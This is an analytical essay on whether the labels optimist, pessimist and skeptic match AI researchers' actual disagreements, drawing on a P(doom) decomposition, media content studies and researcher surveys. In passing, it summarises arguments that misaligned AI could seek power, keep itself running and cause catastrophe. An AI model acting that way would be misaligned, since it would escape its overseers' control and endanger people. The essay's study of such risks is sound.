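# Optimists, Pessimists and Skeptics: Do the Labels Match What AI Researchers Disagree About?

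## The three labels and the questions beneath them

Writers who cover the disagreement over where artificial intelligence is heading often sort the people who build and study it into optimists, pessimists and skeptics. An optimist expects AI's effects to be good on the whole. A pessimist expects catastrophe. The press calls pessimists "doomers", a label many of them reject. What a skeptic doubts varies from one article to the next. Some writers add accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. This sorting appears in films, news coverage and opinion essays such as *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), where "the Doomsayers" are the loudest faction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists "doomer" and "accelerationist" as name-calling, and as a sign that the online argument has started to turn tribal.

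The three main labels don't all answer the same question. Optimists and pessimists rate an outcome, while skeptics doubt a claim, and the claim can be either of two. Capability skeptics doubt that AI will become very capable, and risk skeptics doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. Field's term "AI risk skepticism" covers only the second kind of doubt, specifically about the threats that people expect from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work).

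Someone can be a capability skeptic without being a risk skeptic, or the reverse. A researcher who expects AI to outdo every human scientist but remain an obedient tool is skeptical only about risk. One who thinks AGI is a century away, but would be lethal if anyone built it, is a capability skeptic. A risk skeptic also doesn't have to be optimistic about AI. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, flatly rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but considers what the big technology companies are already doing bad enough. That view doesn't fit well on a single scale from optimist to pessimist.

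"Doomer" is also ambiguous. An undated question-and-answer page, *What is an "AI doomer"?*, lists several senses, including the belief that extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent, which it calls uncommon. It also says that many "doomers" are optimistic about technological progress in general, but not about AI.

By late 2026, some self-described skeptics fit neither sense of the word neatly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "responsible AI scepticism" whose holders accept that AI is improving fast. Williams cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's model Claude, and dismisses the claim that such systems are fancy autocomplete. The remaining doubts are about how quickly AI will improve itself, how far it will surpass people, and how soon daily life will change. To classify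 such a view, one has to ask about each of these separately.

### Six questions

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, so the date depends on the level. Field's survey defined AGI as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. A respondent who was thinking of a system that can do most office work would probably give an earlier date, even if they agreed with everyone else about the technology.

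*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI improves once it can do much of the work of AI research itself. Two researchers who both expect AGI in 2030 may disagree about whether the systems of 2031 will be slightly better or beyond human understanding. Williams divides the view held by many people in AI safety into three claims: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and so speed itself up, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Only the first two are about takeoff, and a person can accept both while doubting the third.

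*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make a very capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. This is a question about engineering, not about when AGI will arrive, although an early arrival would leave researchers less time to work on alignment.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into everyday use across the economy, and it can lag far behind invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and because untested drugs are dangerous. So a forecaster could expect astonishing AI systems in 2028 and still think hospitals will look fairly familiar in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight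 First Amendment Institute in which they reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so calling AI "normal" does not mean they think it is unimportant.

*Society's response* covers what governments, companies and the public do about the harms and upheavals that AI brings. This is a separate question from diffusion, because how fast a technology spreads doesn't determine how well society handles it. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one of many defenses and say the most neglected is resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb shocks. Someone who agrees with them may think alignment is very hard and still think disaster is unlikely.

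*Preferred policy* is what a person wants done. Field offered respondents four positions on AGI: never build it; build it eventually, but not soon; build it soon, but not as fast as possible; or build more powerful systems as fast as possible. The last is roughly the accelerationist position. Forecasts alone can't settle the choice, which also depends on which risks a person thinks are worth taking for which benefits.

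Kapoor and colleagues give the clearest case of people who share a forecast but favor opposite policies. Their chart places people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between new capabilities and real effects. They put many chief executives of AI companies in the corner for high power and little attention to bottlenecks, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. The press would call the executives optimists and the critics pessimists. The chart comes from the announcement of Kapoor and colleagues' own research organization, which they place in the corner they consider too empty, and other people might choose different axes. But the overlap between executives and critics doesn't depend on the axes, because a person who expects superintelligence to overwhelm every institution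 has a reason to rush toward it or to stop it, depending on their other beliefs.

Any answer to one of the six questions is logically compatible with any answer to another, though some combinations are odd and some answers are evidence for or against others. Surveys are needed to find out whether researchers' actual answers correlate.

### How three researchers can reach the same P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, point out that there is no standard method for making this estimate. Each person relies on their own judgment of timelines, alignment difficulty, the capacity of governments and the ways things could go wrong, so P(doom) combines answers to several of the six questions in one number. Grey and Segerie add that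 published figures are hard to compare because many people give no time limit, and "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of human control or something looser.

A simple model shows how much the compression loses. Let

P(doom) = P(AGI arrives this century) × P(it is misaligned, if it arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it is misaligned).

The first factor is a timeline. The second depends mostly on alignment difficulty. The third depends on takeoff speed and society's response, since both affect whether people could notice and contain a misaligned system. The example below shows how the estimates of three hypothetical researchers would change if one factor rose to 100% and the others stayed the same.

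| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives this century | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| It is misaligned, if it arrives | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Catastrophe follows, if it is misaligned | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **P(doom)** | **9.5%** | **9.6%** | **9.5%** |
| P(doom) if AGI is certain to arrive | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| P(doom) if any AGI is certain to be misaligned | 47.5% | 16% | 19% |
| P(doom) if misaligned AGI is certain to be catastrophic | 19% | 24% | 47.5% |

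All three would tell a journalist "about 10%." But A and B disagree on every factor, as do B and C, and A and C agree only on the timeline.

The same news would also change their estimates by very different amounts. If a laboratory built AGI tomorrow, B's estimate would more than double, while the other two would barely change because A and C already expected it. If researchers showed that every known training method produces misaligned systems, A's estimate would rise to nearly one half and B's only to 16%. C's would rise most on evidence that nobody could contain a misaligned system. Raising a factor to 1 divides the product by the factor's old value, so bad news raises a researcher's estimate most when it concerns the step he or she had thought least likely. By contrast, a guarantee that alignment always succeeds would reduce all three estimates to zero.

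The labels an interviewer would give A, B and C depend on the question asked. If the question is whether AGI is coming, B looks like a capability skeptic and the others look like believers. If it is whether alignment will fail, A is the optimist. If it is what happens if alignment does fail, A is the most pessimistic of the three and C the least.

The model is cruder than one a careful forecaster would use, and it leaves out catastrophes that people cause by deliberately misusing AI. Its structure comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which multiplies six conditional probabilities, 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and raised the total to more than 10% a year later, according to a summary of the report, *Power-Seeking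 AI and Existential Risk*.

A standing objection to the method is that splitting a claim into enough steps, each with a modest-sounding probability, will produce a small total, and may miss routes to the same outcome that skip a step. In a discussion of the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that this was a real worry, but replied that leaving a claim whole can obscure how many things must all be true at once. As a partial check, an appendix to the report restates the argument with fewer premises. The objection bears on whether 5% is the right total, but not on the method's use here, which is to show that people who agree on a total may agree on little else.

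Published estimates give another reason to doubt the labels. In Grey and Segerie's list, the estimate for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, is 10–20%. The estimate for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable systems, is 10–25%. If "optimists" are the people who build AI and "pessimists" are the people who warn about it, these two get opposite labels even though their estimates overlap.

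Real arguments can be taken apart in much the same way. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, a paper they revised in September 2026, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and to find where opposing chains of reasoning part. One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. The analysis traces their dispute to three roots:

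- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace;
- whether a wide population of well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable;
- whether the historical pattern, in which countermeasures follow each new technology, holds for a disaster that allows no second try.

The first source of disagreement is largely takeoff speed, and the other two concern what defenses could do after something goes wrong. "Optimist against pessimist" describes the pair fairly, but a reader would need to know all three sources to see what evidence could bring them closer.

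Among the roots of the disagreements on existential risk in that corpus, 40% were beliefs about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and 11% were conflicts of values. The speakers were podcast guests, not a representative sample of the field. Machines did most of the coding, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196. The results are only a first indication, but they favor looking for the dispute in questions like the first five above.

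### What to expect if the labels fit

If the labels match real camps, data on researchers' views should show three patterns. Members of a camp should largely agree with one another on each question. The camps should differ from each other on each question. And a person's view on one question should predict their views on the rest.

Readers need both the agreement test and the difference test, because averages alone can mislead. Suppose three optimists and three pessimists each give a probability that AGI will arrive by 2040. In one case the optimists say 28%, 30% and 32%, and the pessimists say 48%, 50% and 52%. In another the optimists say 5%, 30% and 55%, and the pessimists say 25%, 50% and 75%. In both cases the averages are 30% and 50%, so the between-group disagreement is 20 points and a headline could correctly report that pessimists expect AGI sooner. But the within-group disagreement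 is tiny in the first case and large in the second, where one optimist gives a higher figure than two of the three pessimists. The gap between the camps accounts for 97% of the variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) in the first case and 19% in the second.

For the prediction test, suppose that out of 100 researchers, half expect AGI before 2035 and half think alignment is very hard. If 40 of the 50 with early timelines also think alignment is very hard, someone who knows a researcher's timeline can guess their view on alignment correctly 80 times in 100. If only 25 do, knowing the timeline doesn't help, and about half the guesses will be right. Camps that pass the first two tests on every question will also pass this one. The reverse doesn't hold, because views could vary together along a smooth scale with no gaps, which would make any border between "optimist" and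 "pessimist" arbitrary.

For all three tests, the labels have to come from somewhere other than the answers. If an analyst calls everybody with a P(doom) above 20% a pessimist, pessimists will have a higher P(doom) by definition. It also matters whether a label applies to a person or to a statement, because one person can make both optimistic and pessimistic statements. Koçak and colleagues labeled conclusions, and when they paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, 40 of the 9,222 pairs had the same speaker for both conclusions.

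That corpus also suggests that people in the same camp may share a conclusion but not the reasons for it. The leading reason on the optimistic side, given by 10 speakers, was that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved. The first is a doubt about capability, while the second is a claim about alignment that would still apply if superintelligence were imminent.

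If views do cluster, some of the clustering would be reasonable, since a person who expects AGI very soon has grounds to worry that alignment research won't be ready. Some may come from temperament. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options from a buffet*, admits to being "very strongly motivated by the type of guy I'd be" for holding a belief about AI, and describes being drawn to beliefs that suit someone upbeat who likes markets and technology. Both causes would produce the same correlations in a survey, but someone who worries because they expect AGI soon should worry less if AGI starts to look further away, while someone whose views come from temperament may not.

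### The case for the labels

The labels are short enough for a news story, which has no room for six probability distributions per person. Some people also choose such labels for themselves, as Williams does with "responsible AI scepticism", and it would be strange to reject the way they describe themselves. Field's survey found two clusters of belief among AI experts, which is at least the kind of pattern we would expect from the labels.

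A coarse label can also be informative without describing every individual accurately. Even in the example, where the camps overlap heavily, someone who knew only a researcher's label would guess that researcher's views better than someone who knew nothing. The labels work very well at the extremes. Grey and Segerie list Yampolskiy at 99.9% and LeCun below 0.01%, and a reader who had heard Yampolskiy called a pessimist and LeCun an optimist could tell which figure was whose.

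The best numerical support comes from Koçak and colleagues, who asked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each optimist–pessimist pair. The answer was no for 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on AI's effects on human relationships. The two labels therefore usually mark a contradiction on existential risk, but not on the other two topics.

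## How essays, film and news coverage sort researchers

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders used vocabulary and motive to sort people in AI into three factions in a 2023 essay, which Schneier also posted as *AI Risks* on his blog, Schneier on Security. The "doomsayers" talk about safety and fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, are in this group. The "reformers" talk about ethics or integrity and concentrate on existing harms, such as racist policing and hiring systems that mark women down. They include Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. The "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders discuss Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, under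 this heading, and think that some warriors are mainly after money.

None of the three factions is labeled optimistic or skeptical, and people who would get those labels elsewhere are mentioned only in passing. Reid Hoffman, who wants to accelerate the technology, appears among the warriors as an example of the investors fighting regulation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks appears only for his reply to the doomsayers, that the dangers won't be sudden and people will have time to change course. That is a position on takeoff speed, which factions defined by motive don't capture. Beliefs don't match jobs neatly either, since Schneier and Sanders remark that many of the doomsayers are building AI at full speed.

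They also describe doomsayers as worried about the far future and reformers as worried about the present. A commenter called Medo objected under the blog post that this was already out of date in 2023, because many people had come to expect human-level AI within ten years. The objection applies to any division into "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, because these labels conflate how soon a harm will come with how large it will be. For example, a catastrophe expected by 2030 is a near-term concern, while discrimination by hiring software could easily last until 2060.

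### Sorting by mood: "The AI Doc"

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who has a baby on the way, asks dozens of experts whether his child will be all right. The Fox News reviewer says the film has three parts, featuring alarmists, then optimists, then the heads of AI companies. Roher also asks whether people should still be having children, which separates alarmists from optimists quite well. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Movie Review*, many of the worried speakers say they wouldn't have a child now, while nearly all the optimists call this the best time in history to have one. Their answers show how they feel about the future as a whole, but not their reasons.

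The speakers in the two parts hardly address each other's arguments. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the worried speakers, explains that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power and keep itself running. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, says that people who share a planet with much smarter beings that want other things shouldn't expect to fare well. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, and Beff Jezos, the online name of a leading accelerationist, answer that technology has been good for people in the past. The worried speakers, especially Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, readily agree. One group is talking about control and the other about benefits, so both could be right. Viewers would need some understanding of alignment to choose between them, but Mowshowitz can't remember hearing the word.

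Mowshowitz sides with the worried, and takes the optimists' reliance on good cheer as a sign that they have no good case for "nothing to worry about". But a film includes only the arguments its speakers happened to make, and Mowshowitz, citing the economist Robin Hanson, accepts that there may be better arguments that the risk is low.

A three-part summary of the film also leaves out some of the people interviewed. Between the optimists and the company heads, Mowshowitz describes another set of interviews, in which Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others discuss deepfakes, inequality and AI's use of power and water. These speakers roughly match Schneier and Sanders's reformers, and they belong with neither the optimists nor the people who predict the end of days.

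The film groups the company heads together by job. Altman wants to make AI safe by releasing it in steps and testing it, Dario Amodei asks for government help with coordination, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind adds that coordination would have to be international. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, appears with the optimists instead. She talks mostly about benefits but doesn't dismiss existential risk. The film separates the two Amodeis even though they run the same company and nothing in Mowshowitz's account suggests that they disagree.

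Still, people on both sides called the film fair, including Beff Jezos and Rob Bensinger. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international treaty because it expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. If each side recognizes its own case in the film, the editing probably didn't create the division alone.

### More camps, or fewer

Writers who find two or three camps too few usually add another. Gilardi and colleagues, for instance, sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Other writers use only two camps. Prospect contrasts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, with "AI prophets" such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

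Adding camps describes researchers more accurately, but each camp still combines answers to several questions. The chart by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan avoids some of this by letting views on AI's power and on bottlenecks vary separately. But it still sorts people into four boxes, without regard to how hard they think alignment is.

Any map drawn from public debate, whatever its axes, probably undercounts people who think AI is not very important, because they have little reason to write essays about it or appear in a documentary.

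*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to describe the disagreements by question instead of sorting people into camps. It is also the source for the description of Gilardi and colleagues' four narratives given above. Anthis and colleagues used software to find clusters of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets, the earliest from 2018, and held 57 interviews with people who work in AI, some in 2021 and some in 2023. They identified three debates. The debate about method is over whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from huge amounts of data. The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is a tool or more like a coworker. The debate about morality is largely over whether to slow AI development or speed it up, and it is the only one that resembles the familiar contest between pessimists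 and optimists.

The interviews give the labels some support on moral questions. Interviewees who engaged with these questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks rather than both. Optimism also seemed to go with the belief that new abilities emerge as models grow, while critics of hype liked describing language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat words without understanding them. But Anthis and colleagues give no counts for either pattern, and one author coded all the interviews. That author found the interviewees through LinkedIn events, and only 16% of them were researchers, a smaller share than managers or data scientists.

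Individual interviewees could also be hard to classify. One, called Raymond, ridiculed the idea of building something more powerful than people and then enslaving it, but two years later said that AI might pull humanity out of its "current downward spiral". A journalist could have accurately quoted Raymond as either a pessimist or an optimist.

The word clusters are no easier to divide into camps. In the tweets, the words closest to the topic of existential risk include "utopia" as well as "destroy" and "wipe out". People who expect salvation and people who expect ruin may use similar terms, or they may be writing about each other, and software that groups words by context can't distinguish between these explanations.

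### What coders have counted in the news

The essay and the film are single examples. Researchers use content analysis to find out how news coverage usually works, coding many texts by stated categories and counting the results.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, and the rest had no clear lean. Only a third were one-sided, with 18% mentioning only benefits and 15% only costs. Praise for AI that worked well and complaints about its limits each appeared in more than half of the articles.

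Few of the newspaper articles contained grand promises or warnings of extinction, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent. Disappointment with AI was more common than hype, and mild skepticism about its capabilities was much more common than talk of doom. But 90% of the articles dealt mainly with the present, and criticizing today's systems doesn't commit anyone to a view of later ones.

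The articles did divide sharply by whom they cited. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, but in just 12% of those that cited nobody with such a stake. That 59-point gap is about twice the gap between the *Wall Street Journal* (58%) and the *Washington Post* (29%). The choice of sources may not have caused the difference, because a journalist who covers a product launch will call different people from one who investigates a failure. University researchers also tended to sound positive about systems they were building themselves, so a speaker's employer isn't a reliable guide to tone.

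Journalists, rather than researchers, do most of the interpreting of AI in newspapers. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analyzed 1,588 articles from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, covering the two years to November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Eleven coders looked for six "frames", or storylines about AI, and noted who voiced each one. Journalists voiced 63% of the frames, compared with 13% for business people and 11.5% for scientists. Progress was the most common frame, at 35.5% of the total, and the positions within it were mostly favorable.

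Uncertainty came next, with 16%. This frame covers the view that AI isn't good enough yet or isn't improving fast enough, and it is the closest any of these content analyses comes to coding capability skepticism. The coders treated euphoria and apocalypse as two positions within a single frame, "boon and bane". Both frames were more likely to appear when scientists were speaking. Scientists therefore tended to appear alongside both the most dramatic claims about AI and doubts about what it can do, though they may not have been the same scientists.

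When Zai and colleagues reanalyzed the coverage with software, politicians became the most frequent speakers, with 33% of all voices instead of the 3% found by hand coding. This was because the software counted anyone an article named as doing something, whether or not they offered a view of AI. Positions within the progress frame, mostly favorable in the hand coding, now came out mostly unfavorable. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's poor handling of context. A sentence that dismisses a danger may use the same words as one that warns of it. Anyone who tried to find optimists and pessimists by measuring the tone of words would have the same problem.

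#### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before the chatbot's release with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 free English-language news sites, and the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used a program that labels sentences by the kind of situation they describe. For example, it would label "artists warn against AI images" as a warning, with artists as the speakers. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

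Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, although mentions of unspecified threats also roughly doubled. News coverage could therefore become more alarming without giving more space to people who expect extinction. The sample ends on May 31, 2023, one day after experts published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so it contains almost none of the coverage that followed.

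Spanish newspapers gave fears for humanity a prominent place among the AI risks they discussed. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 texts published in six newspapers between December 2022 and November 2023 for *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*. They extracted passages containing the word "risk" and sorted 547 statements by who or what was in danger. Civilization and humanity had the largest share at 27.7%, compared with 26.5% for individuals and 17.9% for the economy.

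Those percentages are shares of the risk statements, not of all the coverage. Even if each of the 152 statements about civilization came from a different text, they would appear in less than 6% of the texts. Counting warnings that don't use the word "risk" would raise the figure. The category is also broad, covering autonomous weapons and disinformation campaigns as well as loss of control over superintelligent systems.

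García-Orosa and colleagues also describe two sides, people who amplify the risks and people who play them down. Their examples of the second group have little in common beyond that conclusion. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, compares worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which is mainly a claim about timelines. Bill Gates calls the risks real but manageable. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, compares the fears to old panics about radio and the bicycle. All three are risk skeptics to some degree, but a sudden leap in AI's abilities would undermine Cordón's argument but not Gates's.

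#### Politics and vocabulary

News coverage can also be divided by political leaning, which doesn't match the camps either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to find 36,793 negative effects of AI in 12,385 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The model also sorted the effects into seven domains, and its labels matched human labels well on a sample of 300. The emphasis varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles but 25% of the Israeli ones, while misuse by malicious actors appeared in 39% of the Australian articles and 31% of the American ones. Because the study included only articles with negative effects, its figures don't measure how negative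 the coverage was overall.

In the American articles, outlets on the right covered discrimination and toxic content more than outlets on the left did (36% against 25%). Outlets on the right were concerned about chatbots biased against conservatives, while those on the left were concerned about mortgage algorithms that turn down applicants of color.

The domain of safety failures and limitations is even more mixed. Articles from the left tended to be about chatbots with crude guardrails that break easily, while articles from the right tended to be about loss of control and extinction. A single percentage for the domain therefore combines worries that AI is too weak with worries that it is too powerful, so the concerns of a capability skeptic and a pessimist would both count toward it.

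Schneier and Sanders recommend using vocabulary to decode the speaker, but this has similar problems. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) draws on 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Of the 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models, 45.5% used wording that presents a model as an agent, and 8.8% explicitly attributed mental abilities to one. Mental language varied by outlet but not significantly by region.

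Journalists described AI in human terms for different reasons. Some were repeating a company's promotion, some were using shorthand, and some were attacking the technology, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". A person who says that a model "thinks" might therefore be an enthusiast, an alarmed critic or someone using shorthand.

### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

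Schneier and Sanders worry that predictions of apocalypse will distract people from more immediate concerns, but they don't test whether this happens. García-Orosa and colleagues suspect that some technology companies want this distraction, because attention to distant dangers could delay regulation. Their evidence for the motive is what critics say in the newspapers. The philosopher Émile Torres, for example, complains that the focus on AI gives the companies behind it "a kind of free pass". Even Max Tegmark, who heads a nonprofit concerned with extreme dangers from technology, thinks companies gain from a divide between people who care about fairness and people who care about extinction.

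The monthly counts from Spain show little sign that risks to civilization crowded out present harms. García-Orosa and colleagues found 31 statements about risks to civilization in May 2023 and 42 in November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Statements about risks to the economy also rose, from 9 to 16. In April, the counts were high for both risks to civilization and risks to individuals, at 25 and 24. Ryazanov and colleagues likewise saw coverage of vague threats and specific abuses increase together. But a busy news month can raise every count at once, and OpenAI's board also briefly removed Altman that November. Present harms might have received even more coverage without the summit.

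The amount of news coverage a risk gets also doesn't show how much readers worry about it. Only an experiment could show whether reading about extinction makes people care less about biased software. Framing can change opinion. García-Orosa and colleagues cite an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which people who saw AI presented as social progress supported it more than people who saw it presented as a Pandora's box. But a fall in support for AI could come with more concern about every kind of harm, so this result doesn't show that concern about one harm reduces concern about another.

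Anthis and colleagues raise a different worry about warnings, that investors told "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" may hear only "superintelligence is coming." Their example is Altman's statement that Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned to slow AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues didn't measure how often warnings backfire this way, but if that is common, warnings may do more to speed up AI than to distract from its present harms.

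### What it would take to show that coverage runs on camps

None of these studies codes experts' positions on timelines, takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. For each of the six questions, the table lists the nearest category from any of the studies.

| Question | Nearest category | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Whether an article expects AI's future to be better or worse than its present (Vicsek and colleagues) | When any given ability will arrive |
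| Takeoff speed | Word clusters about acceleration (Anthis and colleagues) | Whether AI speeds up its own improvement |
| Alignment difficulty | Safety failures and limitations (Allaham and colleagues) | Whether anyone could fix them |
| Diffusion | Economic consequences (Zai and colleagues) | How fast the consequences spread |
| Society's response | Calls for regulation and education (Zai and colleagues) | Whether the measures would work |
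| Preferred policy | Slow down or speed up (Anthis and colleagues) | Individual positions in the news, since the category comes mainly from interviews |

The claim that coverage sorts researchers into camps therefore rests mostly on examples, such as the film and the essay on three factions. The counts don't refute the claim, because a coder who recorded only the overall balance of benefits and costs would call an article mixed even if it achieved that balance by quoting one enthusiast and one alarmist. The few articles about AI's long-term future could also rely heavily on camps even if most articles don't use them.

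The studies also can't be combined into a history of the coverage. Vicsek and colleagues used three American newspapers with paywalls, and Ryazanov and colleagues left out two of them for that reason. Allaham and colleagues couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. None of the samples runs past 2024, so they miss the past two years of coverage, when far more capable systems were in the news.

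A study designed for this purpose would start with articles that quote at least two named researchers on the future of AI. For each researcher, coders would record any label the journalist used, whether the article set that person against someone else, and the person's position on each of the six questions, with "not stated" as an option. People would have to do the coding, or at least check a large sample of it, because the software's results differed so much from the human coders' in Zai and colleagues' comparison. The coders who recorded positions shouldn't see the labels, because they might fill gaps with what they expect a "doomer" to think.

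The results would then need an outside comparison, because journalists may pick unusual researchers. Suppose a survey found that 15% of researchers put P(doom) above 50% and 25% put it below 1%, so that 40% held one of these two views. If 80% of the researchers quoted in the news came from these two groups, journalists would be quoting them at twice the rate expected by chance. If 40% did, the coverage would be representative on this point. Comparing the coverage with the quoted researchers' own papers would show whether people with the same label agree on anything besides the outcome.

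## Large surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of the field can help show whether the researchers journalists quote are unusual. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one of its surveys. In October 2023, the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

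Those answers are now three years old. The group surveyed researchers again in 2024, but a year later AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon." For testing the labels, the 2023 survey's forecasts matter less than its evidence on whether the hopeful researchers and the fearful ones are different people.

### Hope and fear in the same people

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, which they defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because respondents were asked to assume the technology will exist, someone who thinks it is a century away can still give any answer.

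68.3% of respondents, the "net optimists", thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48.4% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about 33% of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484) were optimists who saw a serious chance of disaster. Among the net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

In the whole sample, 57.8% gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, so the other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

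| | Extremely bad outcome at least 5% likely | Less than 5% likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes likelier than bad | 33% | 35% | 68% |
| Bad outcomes at least as likely as good | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Total | 58% | 42% | 100% |

Most of the respondents who gave disaster at least a 5% chance were therefore optimists. The label is still somewhat informative, because 78% of the respondents in the second row gave disaster at least that chance, compared with 48% in the first. But it does poorly on the prediction test. Guessing "at least 5%" for every respondent would be right 58% of the time, and changing the guess to "less than 5%" for the optimists would raise that only to 60%.

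Five percent is a low threshold for a serious chance of disaster, and only 38% of all respondents would meet a threshold of 10%. Expecting a good outcome is also consistent with seeing a 5% chance of disaster. A patient can expect an operation to go well and still accept a 5% chance of dying from it. That patient can correctly be called an optimist, but does not necessarily think the operation is safe.

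The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites a 2023 Generation Lab poll that asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of the professors, 72% were optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. The first figure is close to the share of net optimists in the AI Impacts survey, and it would support a headline that most experts are optimistic. The headline would be true, but readers could easily take it to mean that most experts aren't worried, and the poll's question was too blunt to show whether the optimists also had worries.

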